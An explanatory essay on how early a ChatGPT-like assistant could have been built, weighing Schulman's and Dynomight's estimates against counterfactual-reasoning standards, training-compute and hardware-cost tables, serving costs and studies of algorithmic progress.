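# How early could a system like ChatGPT have been built?

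## What it would mean to build ChatGPT earlier

ChatGPT is a chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. A user types a question or request in ordinary language, and the system writes a reply, which may be an explanation, a letter or working computer code. It had 100 million monthly users two months later and did much to speed up the investment boom in artificial intelligence (AI). Yet the transformer, the type of neural network at its core, was already five years old at the launch. Could someone have built such an assistant in 2018, 2019 or 2020, or even earlier, and if so, what was missing? The answer also matters for forecasting. If the missing part was computing power, forecasters of more powerful AI should mostly watch computing power. If all the parts were available but nobody realised what they could make together, the same could be true of some other system today.

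Two published answers differ by more than a decade. John Schulman co-founded OpenAI and, as Kara Manke of UC Berkeley reports, led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT. He gave his answer in an interview with the software company Cursor on 17 December 2025. According to TeamDay's *John Schulman*, he thought a few people with full hindsight could probably have reached the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at launch, in 2018 or 2019. He pointed to nanoGPT, a compact program for training language models that one person wrote and that runs on a single machine. The blogger Dynomight calculates that by late 2005 the supercomputer BlueGene/L was fast enough to train GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, in about six weeks.

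These answers concern different systems, so they don't conflict. GPT-2 continues text that someone has begun, but it can't reliably carry out a request and is much less capable than GPT-3.5. This difference also weakens Schulman's illustration. nanoGPT is good evidence that the job needs few programmers, but the models people train with it are about the size of GPT-2, and GPT-3.5 descends from a model more than a hundred times larger. nanoGPT doesn't show whether a few people in 2018 could have found enough chips.

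### How OpenAI made ChatGPT

The work had three stages, and the first used nearly all the computing power. In that stage, software splits a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. It does this by lowering the average of a penalty, −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. The penalty is 0.69 if the network gave the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. The average falls further if the network learns grammar, then facts, then something of how arguments and computer programs are structured, since all of these help predict the next token.

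The transformer added a mechanism called attention, which lets the calculation at each position draw on every earlier position in the passage. During training, the calculations for all positions run at the same time. Graphics chips are good at that kind of work, so transformers could grow much larger than earlier networks.

This stage produces a base model, which only predicts text. Schulman told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that base models "basically do autocomplete". Someone who typed in a question might get more questions back, and had to write a careful prompt with worked examples to get an answer. Instruction tuning deals with this by training the base model further on examples of requests and good answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare alternative answers, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further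 training shifts the language model toward answers that the second network scores highly.

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, which Schulman's team had built to answer questions with the help of a web browser. The team found that people who ask questions want to ask follow-up questions, so it made the next version conversational. It built that version on GPT-3.5, noticed that it was good at helping with code, and later played down the browsing because the model already contained so much information. Conversation also made the labellers' task easier. Schulman said that asking them to complete a text "in a nice or helpful way" had confused them, whereas everybody has some idea of how a helpful robot should behave.

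The main dates are these:

- June 2017: Google researchers publish the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*.
- June 2017: OpenAI and DeepMind researchers train game players and simulated robots from human comparisons, the method behind RLHF.
- June 2018: OpenAI publishes GPT-1, a transformer that learns to predict text before it learns particular tasks.
- February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters.
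- September 2019: OpenAI applies RLHF to a version of GPT-2.
- January 2020: Google presents Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters.
- May 2020: OpenAI publishes GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters.
- May 2021: Google announces LaMDA, Meena's successor.
- December 2021: OpenAI publishes WebGPT.
- January 2022: OpenAI makes its InstructGPT models, the product of instruction tuning and RLHF, the default in its paid service.
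- Early 2022: GPT-3.5 finishes training.
- March 2022: DeepMind's Chinchilla paper shows that the large models of the day had learned from too little text for their size.
- August 2022: GPT-4, the successor of GPT-3.5, finishes training.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.

GPT-3.5 was ready at the start of 2022 and its successor by August, but ChatGPT did not come out until November. Schulman recalled that the first instruction-tuned versions of GPT-4 excited everyone so much that people forgot about chat for a while. New Savanna (2026) quotes a former OpenAI employee who said that most colleagues did not see at the time that WebGPT's chat interface mattered more than alternatives such as code completion. OpenAI already had all the parts, so some months of the five years had nothing to do with chips or methods.

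### What to build, and what the builders know

"A system like ChatGPT" can mean two things. *GPT-3.5 level* is the quality of the model behind ChatGPT at launch, including useful help with code. A *basic assistant* is a less capable system that holds a conversation and follows simple requests, with frequent errors. Schulman told Patel that Google's early chatbots, Meena and LaMDA, were something like base models that specialised in chat. He said they were very good at it, but their use was mostly for fun, such as taking on a persona, and they could not help him rework his code. By that description, Meena was close to a basic assistant in conversation almost three years before ChatGPT, but far from GPT-3.5 level.

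The answer also depends on what the builders know, which can change it by a decade or more. Under *full hindsight*, builders in the earlier year have today's complete recipe, but no chips, data or models from after that year. Under *hint only*, they know that such a system is possible and roughly what it costs, but have to work out the method themselves. Under *no hindsight*, they know only what researchers had published by that year.

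Dynomight's supercomputer is a good test case if the target is GPT-2 rather than an assistant. With full hindsight, the date could be as early as 2005, if there was enough text to train on. To explore what people could do with only a hint, Dynomight imagines that civilisation collapses and our descendants regain the technology of 2005 a thousand years later. All they remember about language models is that 10²¹ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer) is enough to train a statistical model on masses of text so that it generates useful text. Dynomight calls it debatable whether they would build one with their 2005 machines or wait for those of 2018, but expects them to be earlier than we were, which puts the date somewhere between 2005 and 2019. With no hindsight, the best single piece of evidence is what actually happened, which gives 2019. The hardware is the same in all three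 cases, so the difference of up to 14 years comes from what people knew.

Schulman's own career shows the same gap over a shorter period. His estimate of 2018 or 2019 assumes full hindsight. In 2019 he had seen GPT-2 but, as he later told Patel, "wasn't completely sold" on it revolutionising everything. He redirected his team only after GPT-3. According to Gwern, an independent writer on AI, researchers were disappointed by GPT-3 at first and took about half a year to start saying they had seen it coming all along.

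### Rules for a fair reconstruction

An estimate of how early ChatGPT could have been built is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. Historians and political scientists have argued for decades about when to believe such claims. The best-known checklist comes from *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (Tetlock and Belkin, 1996). As *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (Virmajoki, 2020) presents it, a sound counterfactual should state clearly what changes and what is supposed to follow, and the change should disturb as few established facts as possible. The principles connecting the change to its result should be consistent with each other and with the change, fit accepted theory and the statistics, and have testable implications.

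Full hindsight fails the demand for a small change, because nobody in 2018 could have had a recipe from the 2020s. It can still be a useful assumption. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, separates "plausible-world" counterfactuals, which have to respect what was possible at the time, from "miracle" counterfactuals, which do not. He defends miracle counterfactuals as a way to isolate causes, and Virmajoki agrees that a far-fetched change can still reveal what explains an outcome. Giving the builders the recipe isolates what the chips and text available that year allowed, but doesn't show what anyone was likely to do.

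Lebow's standards are much harder to meet in the no-hindsight case, which is the one needed to judge the likely course of events. He discusses the suggestion that public health measures could have saved many Europeans from the Black Death. People would first have had to recognise that human action could affect the spread of disease, and they would have needed the authority and the will to impose harsh limits on travel and trade. An early ChatGPT without hindsight has the same difficulty. Somebody must believe that a very large text predictor is worth the money, somebody else must pay, and the team must then try conversation instead of the alternatives. Lebow points out that the probability of such a chain falls quickly, so that five steps at even odds leave a probability of about 3 percent. He also warns against concluding that the real course of events was inevitable because any particular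 alternative is improbable.

The connecting principles, which link the change to its consequences, must be consistent with the change itself. The economic historian Robert Fogel claimed that the American economy would have grown almost as fast without railways, partly because inventors would have developed the internal combustion engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster replied that a society able to build cars that early would also have built railways. It would be a similar mistake to argue that builders with the recipe in 2012 would have created enough demand for chips to bring better ones sooner. Perhaps they would have, but we would then no longer be asking what the hardware of 2012 could do.

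Lebow thinks "surgical" changes to the past, which alter one thing and hold everything else fixed, are unrealistic because causes interact. Virmajoki replies that people confuse what would follow if X were different with what the world would look like in the most likely circumstances in which X was different. If the oatmeal vanished from his kitchen, he would eat bread, even though the most likely reason for missing oatmeal is that he never went shopping, in which case there would be no bread either. Virmajoki's reply works for full hindsight, since that question is about capacity and deliberately assumes a miracle. Lebow's objection still applies to no hindsight, because a 2018 in which some laboratory already spent heavily on language models would have differed from the real one in many other ways.

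The working rule is therefore to exclude anachronisms, meaning anything that did not exist in the year being tested. The rule covers chips, text and other models, but exempts whatever knowledge the chosen assumption grants. For example, GPT-2's training text came from web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and upvoted, and Reddit opened only in June 2005. A builder in that year would have needed another way to pick out decent pages. Today's experiments can contain a less visible anachronism. Many small modern models owe part of their quality to text that larger models wrote or filtered, so a cheap, capable assistant from 2025 is weak evidence of what was possible in 2018 until someone repeats the training without that help. Computer code is a borderline case. The ideas in it count as knowledge, but the builders would have to spend time rewriting it for the machines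 they had.

This counterfactual is in one respect easier to test than those about wars and railways. Virmajoki doubts that anyone can properly test the principles behind historical counterfactuals, because experiments in the human sciences are so hard to perform. The most important principle here is that a given training method, with a given amount of text and computation, produces a model of a given quality, and anyone with enough chips can test that today.

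### The ingredient that sets the date

Suppose that ChatGPT needed a fixed set of ingredients, such as enough computing power, a training recipe, enough text, a method of instruction tuning and somebody's conviction that it would work. Suppose also that each was indispensable and became available at some date t. The earliest possible date for the whole system is then

earliest date = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) + b,

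where b is the time it takes to build. The latest arrival decides, and the others could have come ten years sooner without any effect. That ingredient is the *binding constraint*: the one whose earlier arrival would have moved the date of the whole. When two ingredients arrive last together, speeding up either one alone achieves nothing.

In this formula, full hindsight removes the recipe, the method of instruction tuning and the conviction from the list of requirements, leaving computing power, text and building time. So if Schulman is right that a team with full hindsight could have succeeded in 2018 or 2019, there were enough chips and text by then, and the later years were spent finding things out. TeamDay also takes his remark to mean that the barrier was knowledge and conviction. The inference is sound, but the conclusion depends on the accuracy of Schulman's estimate.

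The formula is also too simple, because few of the ingredients are strictly indispensable. Human labour, for example, can partly replace a missing method. Schulman told Patel that a team without RLHF could have come "pretty close" to ChatGPT by having people edit the model's answers, training on the edited versions and repeating the process several times. He thought a single round of training on answers that people had written from scratch would not have been enough.

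The most important tradeoff is between recipe and computation. A better recipe reaches the same quality with fewer operations. Researchers call this saving a *compute-equivalent gain*, and a gain of 8 means that the new recipe needs one eighth of the computation. Let R be the computation that the target takes with the old recipe, C the computation that builders can afford in a given year, and G the gain from the better recipe. Builders can reach the target once C × G is at least R. If C grows by a factor g each year, the better recipe brings the date forward by log G / log g years. For example, if affordable computation doubles every year, a gain of 8 brings the date forward by three years. Spending eight times as much has the same effect. There is therefore no single date when the recipe became good enough, because a worse recipe can reach the target in a later year, when builders can afford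 more computation.

According to a note by Andrej Karpathy, who wrote nanoGPT, OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019 (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Karpathy can now train a model that beats GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests for about $73, in three hours on one machine with eight chips. This 600-fold fall in cost over seven years reflects both better training methods and better, cheaper chips. A builder in 2019 with full hindsight would have had only the better methods, so it is hard to tell from these figures how much they would have gained.

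Extra computation can get more out of a text collection by training on it several times, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, but it cannot supply facts that nobody had yet written down. Within that limit, Schulman's estimate amounts to the claim that today's recipe saves enough computation to close the gap between what a small team could afford in 2018 or 2019 and what OpenAI used for GPT-3.5.

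## The computing power available in each year

The size of that gap depends on how many operations it takes to train a given model and how many operations per dollar the chips of a given year could perform.

### How much computation a model takes

For a transformer with N parameters that trains on D tokens, the computation C in FLOP is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. When the network predicts a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so the prediction takes 2 FLOP per parameter. The training program then works backwards through the network to calculate how a small change in each parameter would have altered the penalty. That takes about twice as much arithmetic, or another 4 FLOP per parameter. The rule leaves out some smaller amounts of arithmetic, such as the part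 of attention that compares positions with one another, and any work that the chips waste or repeat.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took an estimated 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, close to OpenAI's own figure of 3.14 × 10²³. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, a little over an eighth as much. Several small open models of 2023 had about this many parameters and training tokens, so this is a good test of what a modest budget could buy.

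GPT-2 is harder to place. Dynomight compares four estimates:

- The rule gives 1.9 × 10²⁰ for a single pass through GPT-2's training text, but OpenAI made several passes.
- An unsourced claim that training took two days on 256 TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks, would mean about 8 × 10²⁰.
- DeepMind spent about 2.5 × 10²¹ on a model of the same size with 14 times as much text.
- A survey by Sevilla and colleagues also has 2.5 × 10²¹, though Dynomight could not work out how they arrived at it.

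The highest estimate is 13 times the lowest, and Dynomight settles on 10²¹ as a round number.

Even less is known about GPT-3.5, because OpenAI has published neither its size nor the amount of text it was trained on. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects figures on AI models, lists its training compute as 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the database *Compute-intensive models*. That is about eight times the figure for GPT-3 and close to the better documented 2.5 × 10²⁴ for PaLM, a Google model from the same year. But Epoch labels the estimate "speculative", which according to its *Large scale AI models* means that the true value could be 30 times larger or smaller. That range runs from 9 × 10²², well below GPT-3, to 8 × 10²⁵, almost four times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 came between those two models in both date and ability, so its training compute probably lies between theirs, 3 × 10²³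 and 2 × 10²⁵. Those figures still differ by a factor of almost 70, so any date that depends on the exact training compute of GPT-3.5 is also uncertain.

Turning a base model into an assistant takes little extra computation. InstructGPT's additional training took less than 2% as much computation as OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

### What laboratories had already spent

The first training runs of GPT-3's size were for programs that play the board game Go, not language models. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, looked for every model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. The earliest were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017. They took more than ten times as much computation as any model before them. The next was Google's chatbot Meena in January 2020, and GPT-3 followed in May.

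It isn't clear whether AlphaGo Zero took more computation than GPT-3. *Compute-intensive models* gives a figure of 3.4 × 10²³, slightly more than GPT-3. The blogger alexlyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, uses roughly 2 × 10²³, about a third less than GPT-3. All such figures are indirect estimates. One calculation in Epoch's notes starts from the 29 million games AlphaGo Zero played against itself. At 211 moves per game and 0.8 seconds per move, those games took 4.9 billion seconds, but the total computation also depends on how many chips were running, which Epoch had to guess.

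Meena's figure is also uncertain. alexlyzhov calculates 1.8 × 10²³ from 30 days on 2,048 TPU cores, assuming four cores per circuit board. Boards of that generation had eight, which halves the result to 9 × 10²², just under the threshold. Robi Rahman pointed out a similar confusion of chips and boards in alexlyzhov's estimate for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, and the correction lowered that estimate from 2 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²². Whichever figure is right for Meena, no language model before 2020 used nearly as much computation as DeepMind had used on Go in 2017. By alexlyzhov's count, the computation in the largest training runs doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once in the next three years.

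DeepMind had the budget to train GPT-3 in 2017, but perhaps not the right machines. Epoch AI lists AlphaGo Zero's hardware as the first generation of TPUs, which Google designed to run networks that had already been trained, using small integers. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that it counts integer operations for some older models, so a FLOP in one entry may not be the same as in another. Most of AlphaGo Zero's computation also went into playing games, and thousands of games can run in parallel with little communication between chips. When training a language model, all the chips have to combine their results at every step.

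### The same models on 2018 chips

The V100, which Nvidia launched in 2017, was the natural choice for a large training run in 2018. It can perform up to 125 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, the format that suits neural networks. No training run achieves that, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. At 30% of the peak, one V100 performs

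0.3 × 125 × 10¹² × 3,600 ≈ 1.35 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per hour.

Dividing each model's training computation by this number gives the chip-hours. The last column assumes $3 per chip-hour, about what Amazon charged in 2018 for a V100 without a long-term commitment.

| Model | Training computation (FLOP) | V100 chip-hours | Time on 1,024 V100s | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10²¹ | 7,400 | 7 hours | $22,000 |
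| 7 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 4.2 × 10²² | 311,000 | 13 days | $0.9 million |
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 2.3 million | 95 days | $7 million |
| GPT-3.5 (speculative) | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 19 million | 2.1 years | $57 million |

A real training run suggests that 30% is about right. The Russian bank Sber trained ruGPT-3.5, a model with 13 billion parameters, on 512 V100s for around 45 days, making three passes over 300 billion tokens. By the rule of six, that took 7 × 10²² FLOP. The chips could have done 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP in that time at peak speed, so Sber got about 28% of peak. It used half as many chips as the table assumes and still completed a larger run than the 7-billion-parameter example. However, Sber published the model in 2023 and had the software of that time, which builders in 2018 would have had to write themselves. OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on V100s, 10,000 of them according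 to Epoch. The V100 had been on sale since 2017, although few organisations could have assembled that many.

The prices also agree reasonably well with other estimates. Karpathy's figure of $43,000 for GPT-2 is about twice the $22,000 in the table, which is a small difference given how uncertain GPT-2's computation is. For GPT-3, alexlyzhov estimates $5 million to $12 million.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, get a lower figure because they count only the value the hardware loses during the training run. They assume a chip loses about 28% of its value in a year. On that basis, the hardware for the whole development of GPT-3 cost about $4 million, including experiments and failed attempts. They estimate that development takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much computation as the final run, so the final run alone would have cost between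 $1 million and $3.3 million. They also find that cloud prices give results about twice as high on average. Doubling the range gives $2 million to $6.7 million. A cost of $7 million is just above that range, as one would expect for a customer paying the full list price.

The rent shown in the table is only part of the budget. The usual experiments might raise spending on chips to two or three times that amount. In the four projects that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail, including GPT-3, research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total cost. Most teams could not have afforded to buy the chips, because the purchase price is ten to a hundred times the value that a single run uses up. A small team in 2018 would have had to rent them or work for a company that already owned the hardware.

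With these additions, a well-funded start-up could afford the 7-billion-parameter model in 2018, and a large laboratory could afford GPT-3. GPT-3.5 was far more expensive. Halving its $57 million rent, as a rough conversion to the accounting of Cottier and colleagues, gives about $28 million, which isn't far below the $40 million they give for GPT-4, the most expensive run that any company had announced by the end of 2023. If Epoch's estimate is right, a team with about a million dollars for its final run could afford roughly one sixtieth of the computation in GPT-3.5. Schulman's claim about a few people in 2018 or 2019 therefore requires a compute-equivalent gain of around 60 or a much larger budget.

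The problem is much harder with chips just one generation older. Nvidia's P100, from 2016, peaked at about 21 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The V100 was six times faster because Nvidia had added circuits solely for multiplying small matrices, which is most of the work in a neural network. At the same 30% of peak, the 7-billion-parameter model needs 1.8 million P100-hours, or 75 days on 1,024 chips. Leaving aside such jumps, Cottier and colleagues assume that the computation a dollar buys grows by about 38% a year. A year's delay therefore usually saved a builder around a quarter of the cost, but waiting for the V100 saved far more.

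### Whole supercomputers

Governments owned much larger machines than a start-up could rent. Summit, which opened at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee in June 2018, had 4,608 nodes with six V100s each, or 27,648 in all. Its predecessor, Titan, opened in 2012 with 18,688 Nvidia K20X chips, each capable of about 3.9 trillion 32-bit operations per second. BlueGene/L, which IBM built for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for $290 million, reached 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in November 2005. This table shows how long training would take on each machine if one project had all of it. The times for Summit and Titan are based on 30% of peak speed, while the time for BlueGene/L uses Dynomight's assumption that every operation goes into training.

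| Machine | GPT-2 | 7 billion parameters | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 (speculative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueGene/L, 2005 | 41 days | 4.8 years | 35 years | 290 years |
| Titan, 2012 | 13 hours | 22 days | 5.4 months | 3.7 years |
| Summit, 2018 | 16 minutes | 11 hours | 3.5 days | 29 days |

These are lower limits, and the real times would have been longer. The best evidence of how much longer comes from Summit, where Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024, *RedPajama*) trained almost exactly the model in the Summit example, with 7 billion parameters and 1.001 trillion tokens. They could use only 3,072 of the V100s, a ninth of the machine, because other projects were running at the same time and the connections between the nodes were too slow to make use of more.

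Memory was one reason the connections mattered so much. A common way of training takes about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameter, the latest correction to it and running averages of earlier corrections. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs 112 gigabytes, while a V100 in Summit had 16. So Weber and colleagues divided each copy of the model among 24 chips, which constantly passed intermediate results to one another. The 3,072 chips held 128 copies. Each step split a batch of 4 million tokens among the copies and then combined the corrections they computed. Training took about 250,000 steps, one after another. At 30% of peak speed, a step would last about a second and a half and the whole run just over four days.

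With more chips, each would have had less work to do between exchanges of data, unless the batch grew too. The team found in tests that a larger batch would have made the model learn less well. The 11 hours in the table could therefore not have been achieved, and the 29 days for GPT-3.5 probably couldn't have been either. On a ninth of Summit, at 30% of peak speed, training would take about a month for GPT-3 and more than eight months for GPT-3.5.

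The old chips may also have reduced quality. Recent models train in a 16-bit format called bf16, which can represent very small and very large numbers, but the V100 doesn't support it. Weber and colleagues used an older format with a narrower range, so they had to rescale numbers during training to stop small corrections from vanishing, and let the model learn in smaller steps. Averaged over 16 tests, their model scored 4.1 points below Meta's Llama-7B, whose training data they were trying to reproduce, and 1 point below Falcon-7B, another open model. They suspect that the number format and differences in the data both contributed. If so, a model built in 2018 would have been slightly worse than its parameter and token counts suggest.

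The same correction applies to Titan's row. If a project could use only a ninth of the machine, as on Summit, the 7-billion-parameter model would have taken about 200 days in 2012 and GPT-3 four years. Titan's chips had just 6 gigabytes of memory each, so the builders would have had to divide the model among more of them. A government with full hindsight might still have trained the smaller model on Titan within a year, but this would have displaced much of the scientific work the machine was for.

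Dynomight's estimate of 41 days to train GPT-2 on BlueGene/L is optimistic because it uses the machine's speed on Linpack, 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Linpack is a benchmark that involves solving a huge system of linear equations, and supercomputers run it much faster than most other work. At 30% of that speed, training GPT-2 would take four and a half months. BlueGene/L also had 65,536 small nodes with half a gigabyte of memory each, so a single copy of GPT-2 in training, at 24 gigabytes, would have filled about 50 of them. OpenAI used batches of roughly half a million tokens, or about eight tokens per node. With so little work per node, a large share of the time would go into moving data between nodes.

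A laboratory determined to train GPT-2 in 2005 could still have done so by setting BlueGene/L aside for most of a year. GPT-3 was impossible, because at 30% speed its training would have taken more than a century instead of 35 years. Even the 7-billion-parameter model would have taken 16 years at that speed. The later upgrade that doubled BlueGene/L's speed would not have made GPT-3 feasible. Computing power in 2005 was therefore too limited to train a useful assistant, unless later methods can produce one with far less computation than any of these three larger models took.

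### The cost of answering users

A finished model also needs chips every time somebody uses it. Reading or writing a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter, rather than the 6 used in training, because the network makes a prediction without learning from it. But running a model uses the chips less efficiently than training does, because the model writes one token at a time and the chips have to fetch every parameter from memory for each one. Serving many users together reduces this problem, since one fetch can then produce a token for each of them.

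If a reply involves 1,000 tokens, including the conversation so far, a model the size of GPT-3 needs 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to produce it. At 10% of peak speed, this takes one V100 28 seconds and costs 2.3 cents at $3 an hour. The 7-billion-parameter model needs about one second and costs a tenth of a cent. The 10% is an assumption, and a good engineering team might do a few times better.

Showing such a model to the press, investors and a few thousand testers would have cost little compared with the $7 million needed to train it. GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fills 11 of the larger V100 chips that Nvidia sold from 2018. Two servers with eight chips each could have held the model, for about $1,150 a day. At 28 chip-seconds per reply, they could have produced nearly 50,000 replies a day, or about ten each for 5,000 people.

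A free public service with ten million daily users, each getting ten replies a day, would have needed about 32,000 V100s, more than Summit had, and even more at busy hours. Renting them would have cost $2.3 million a day, so after about three days the company would have spent as much on answering questions as on training.

Cottier estimated that a very large deployment of BLOOM, a public model about as big as GPT-3, would take only 20% as much computation as developing it. He has since made what he calls "a big update" to that claim, so the figure is weak evidence. The estimate was also for a smaller service. One of his examples was a year of text equivalent to 1% of the activity on Twitter. That is only around 5 million short posts a day, whereas the ten million users above would get 100 million replies, most of them longer.

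Even at that scale, the company could have covered the cost with a subscription, since ten replies a day at 2.3 cents each come to about $7 a month per user. A model with 7 billion parameters would have needed only about 1,300 V100s, at $93,000 a day, to serve the same ten million daily users. A large technology company could have offered that model for free in 2018, provided it was good enough to attract that many users.

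## How much later training recipes save

A team with about a million dollars in 2018 could have bought one-sixtieth of the computation used to train GPT-3.5, so methods that researchers found later would have to make up the difference.

The compute-equivalent gain from a better method can depend on scale. It can save a lot of compute in a large training run and almost none in a small one. Researchers can therefore write the gain as a function f(C), where a run that takes C operations with the old recipe takes C/f(C) with the new one.

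The gain also depends on which old recipe is used for comparison. For GPT-3.5, it is the one OpenAI used in about 2021, which already included the transformer, so the factor of 60 counts only improvements made after that. A team before 2017 that didn't know about the transformer would have needed more computation than OpenAI did.

### The trend in published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated the savings from the record of published models. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with their scores at predicting text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, an older collection. They started from a formula that DeepMind had fitted to its own models:

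L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the average penalty, and N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before. E is the part of the penalty that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues then let each parameter and token count for more each year, and looked for the yearly increase that best fitted the data. They found that the computation needed for a given score halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

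If the trend continued over the four years between the training of GPT-3.5 and Schulman's estimate, the computation needed for such a model fell by a factor of about 50, which is almost enough. The confidence interval for that factor is 10 to 1,600.

Ho and colleagues give good reasons not to use their trend in this way. The trend implies a 22,000-fold saving between 2014 and 2023, but they never observed even a 10,000-fold saving in their data. Models grew while methods improved, so the two effects are hard to separate. They also say their work gives no compelling evidence that modern methods can make extremely small models perform like much larger ones, which is roughly what a small team in 2018 would have had to do.

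### Retraining the old recipes

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a more direct approach in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, training old and new designs side by side on eight V100s at MIT. In their first set of experiments, they changed one component at a time in a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same penalty.

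| Newer choice | Older choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer | Rescaling them after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a method for adjusting parameters | Stochastic gradient descent, a simpler method | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding, as in the 2017 transformer | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way of rescaling | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
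| Cosine schedule for the size of learning steps | Other common schedules | under 1.05 |

These gains are small, and they overlap. If they were independent, the gains other than AdamW's would multiply to 3.55. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed all of those changes together to approximate a 2017 transformer, the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient. That figure comes from curves fitted to models of several sizes, and a comparison of individual training runs gives 2.7. They compare the effect to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than in a Model T. Replacing one part at a time therefore exaggerates each part's contribution.

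The second set of experiments tested whether the gains grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained three families of models: modern transformers, 2017-style transformers and LSTMs. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a design from 1997 that was standard for language before the transformer. The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs between 1.6 million and 20.5 million. For each family, the removable part of the penalty followed a curve of the form

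L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α).

The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the 2017-style transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. So ten times as much computation reduces the removable penalty by about 19% for either transformer, but only 14% for an LSTM.

The two transformers improve at almost the same rate. If the slight difference in their exponents is real and continues, the modern version would be a little over twice as efficient at the scale of GPT-3. So most of the benefit of today's architecture was available in 2017 to anyone with the transformer paper and enough chips.

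### Balancing model size and text

Builders with hindsight could also avoid a mistake in how laboratories divided computation between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised using most of any added computation to make models larger. With ten times the computation, their rule calls for a model 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper corrected this in 2022 and recommended increasing both about equally, by a factor of 3.2 each for the same tenfold increase. Later researchers traced the mistake to the small size of OpenAI's test models, a miscount of their parameters and a poor choice of training settings.

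Gundlach and colleagues use DeepMind's formula to calculate how much computation the mistake wasted. For a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, the better balance between model size and data cuts the computation needed by a factor of 3.7. The saving grows with scale, so the factor would be about 11 at GPT-3's size if OpenAI had followed the mistaken rule exactly.

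GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while the rule would have given it about 500 billion parameters and far less text. According to the formula, a model with 15 billion parameters trained on 1.2 trillion tokens should have done as well as GPT-3 with about a third of the computation, but it would have needed four times as much text.

### Without the transformer

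The same experiments suggest how much more computation a team would have needed without the transformer. At the easiest level of quality that Gundlach and colleagues compared, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the modern transformer, and at a harder level it needed 29 times as much. They estimate a ratio of about 77 at the typical scale of 2017, roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by their trend.

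The last figure is an extrapolation. By the rule of six, the largest transformer Gundlach and colleagues trained took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The models of 2017 took more than ten times as much compute, and those of 2023 took 65,000 times as much. At the 2023 scale, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 352-fold gain to the transformer, 3.7-fold to the better balance and 2.6-fold to everything else, for a combined gain of about 3,360-fold. If the difference between the LSTM's exponent and the modern transformer's is 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anything from 485 to almost 36,000. An online comment, *I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data*, quotes a total of 6,930 from an earlier version of the paper.

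The test may also have been unfair to the LSTM. The LSTM had only one layer, although a two-layer version did worse, and during training it could trace its errors back only 32 tokens. Few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. But the short passages, at 128 tokens each, may have favored the LSTM, because transformers tend to have a larger advantage on long passages.

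Ho and colleagues estimate a much smaller gain for the transformer, a factor of 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. But they assumed that the transformer reduces the penalty by the same proportion at every scale, so their method couldn't detect an advantage that grows with scale. They also cite an English-to-French translation experiment in which the transformer needed 61 times less computation than a recurrent network from 2014, which is close to the estimate of 77.

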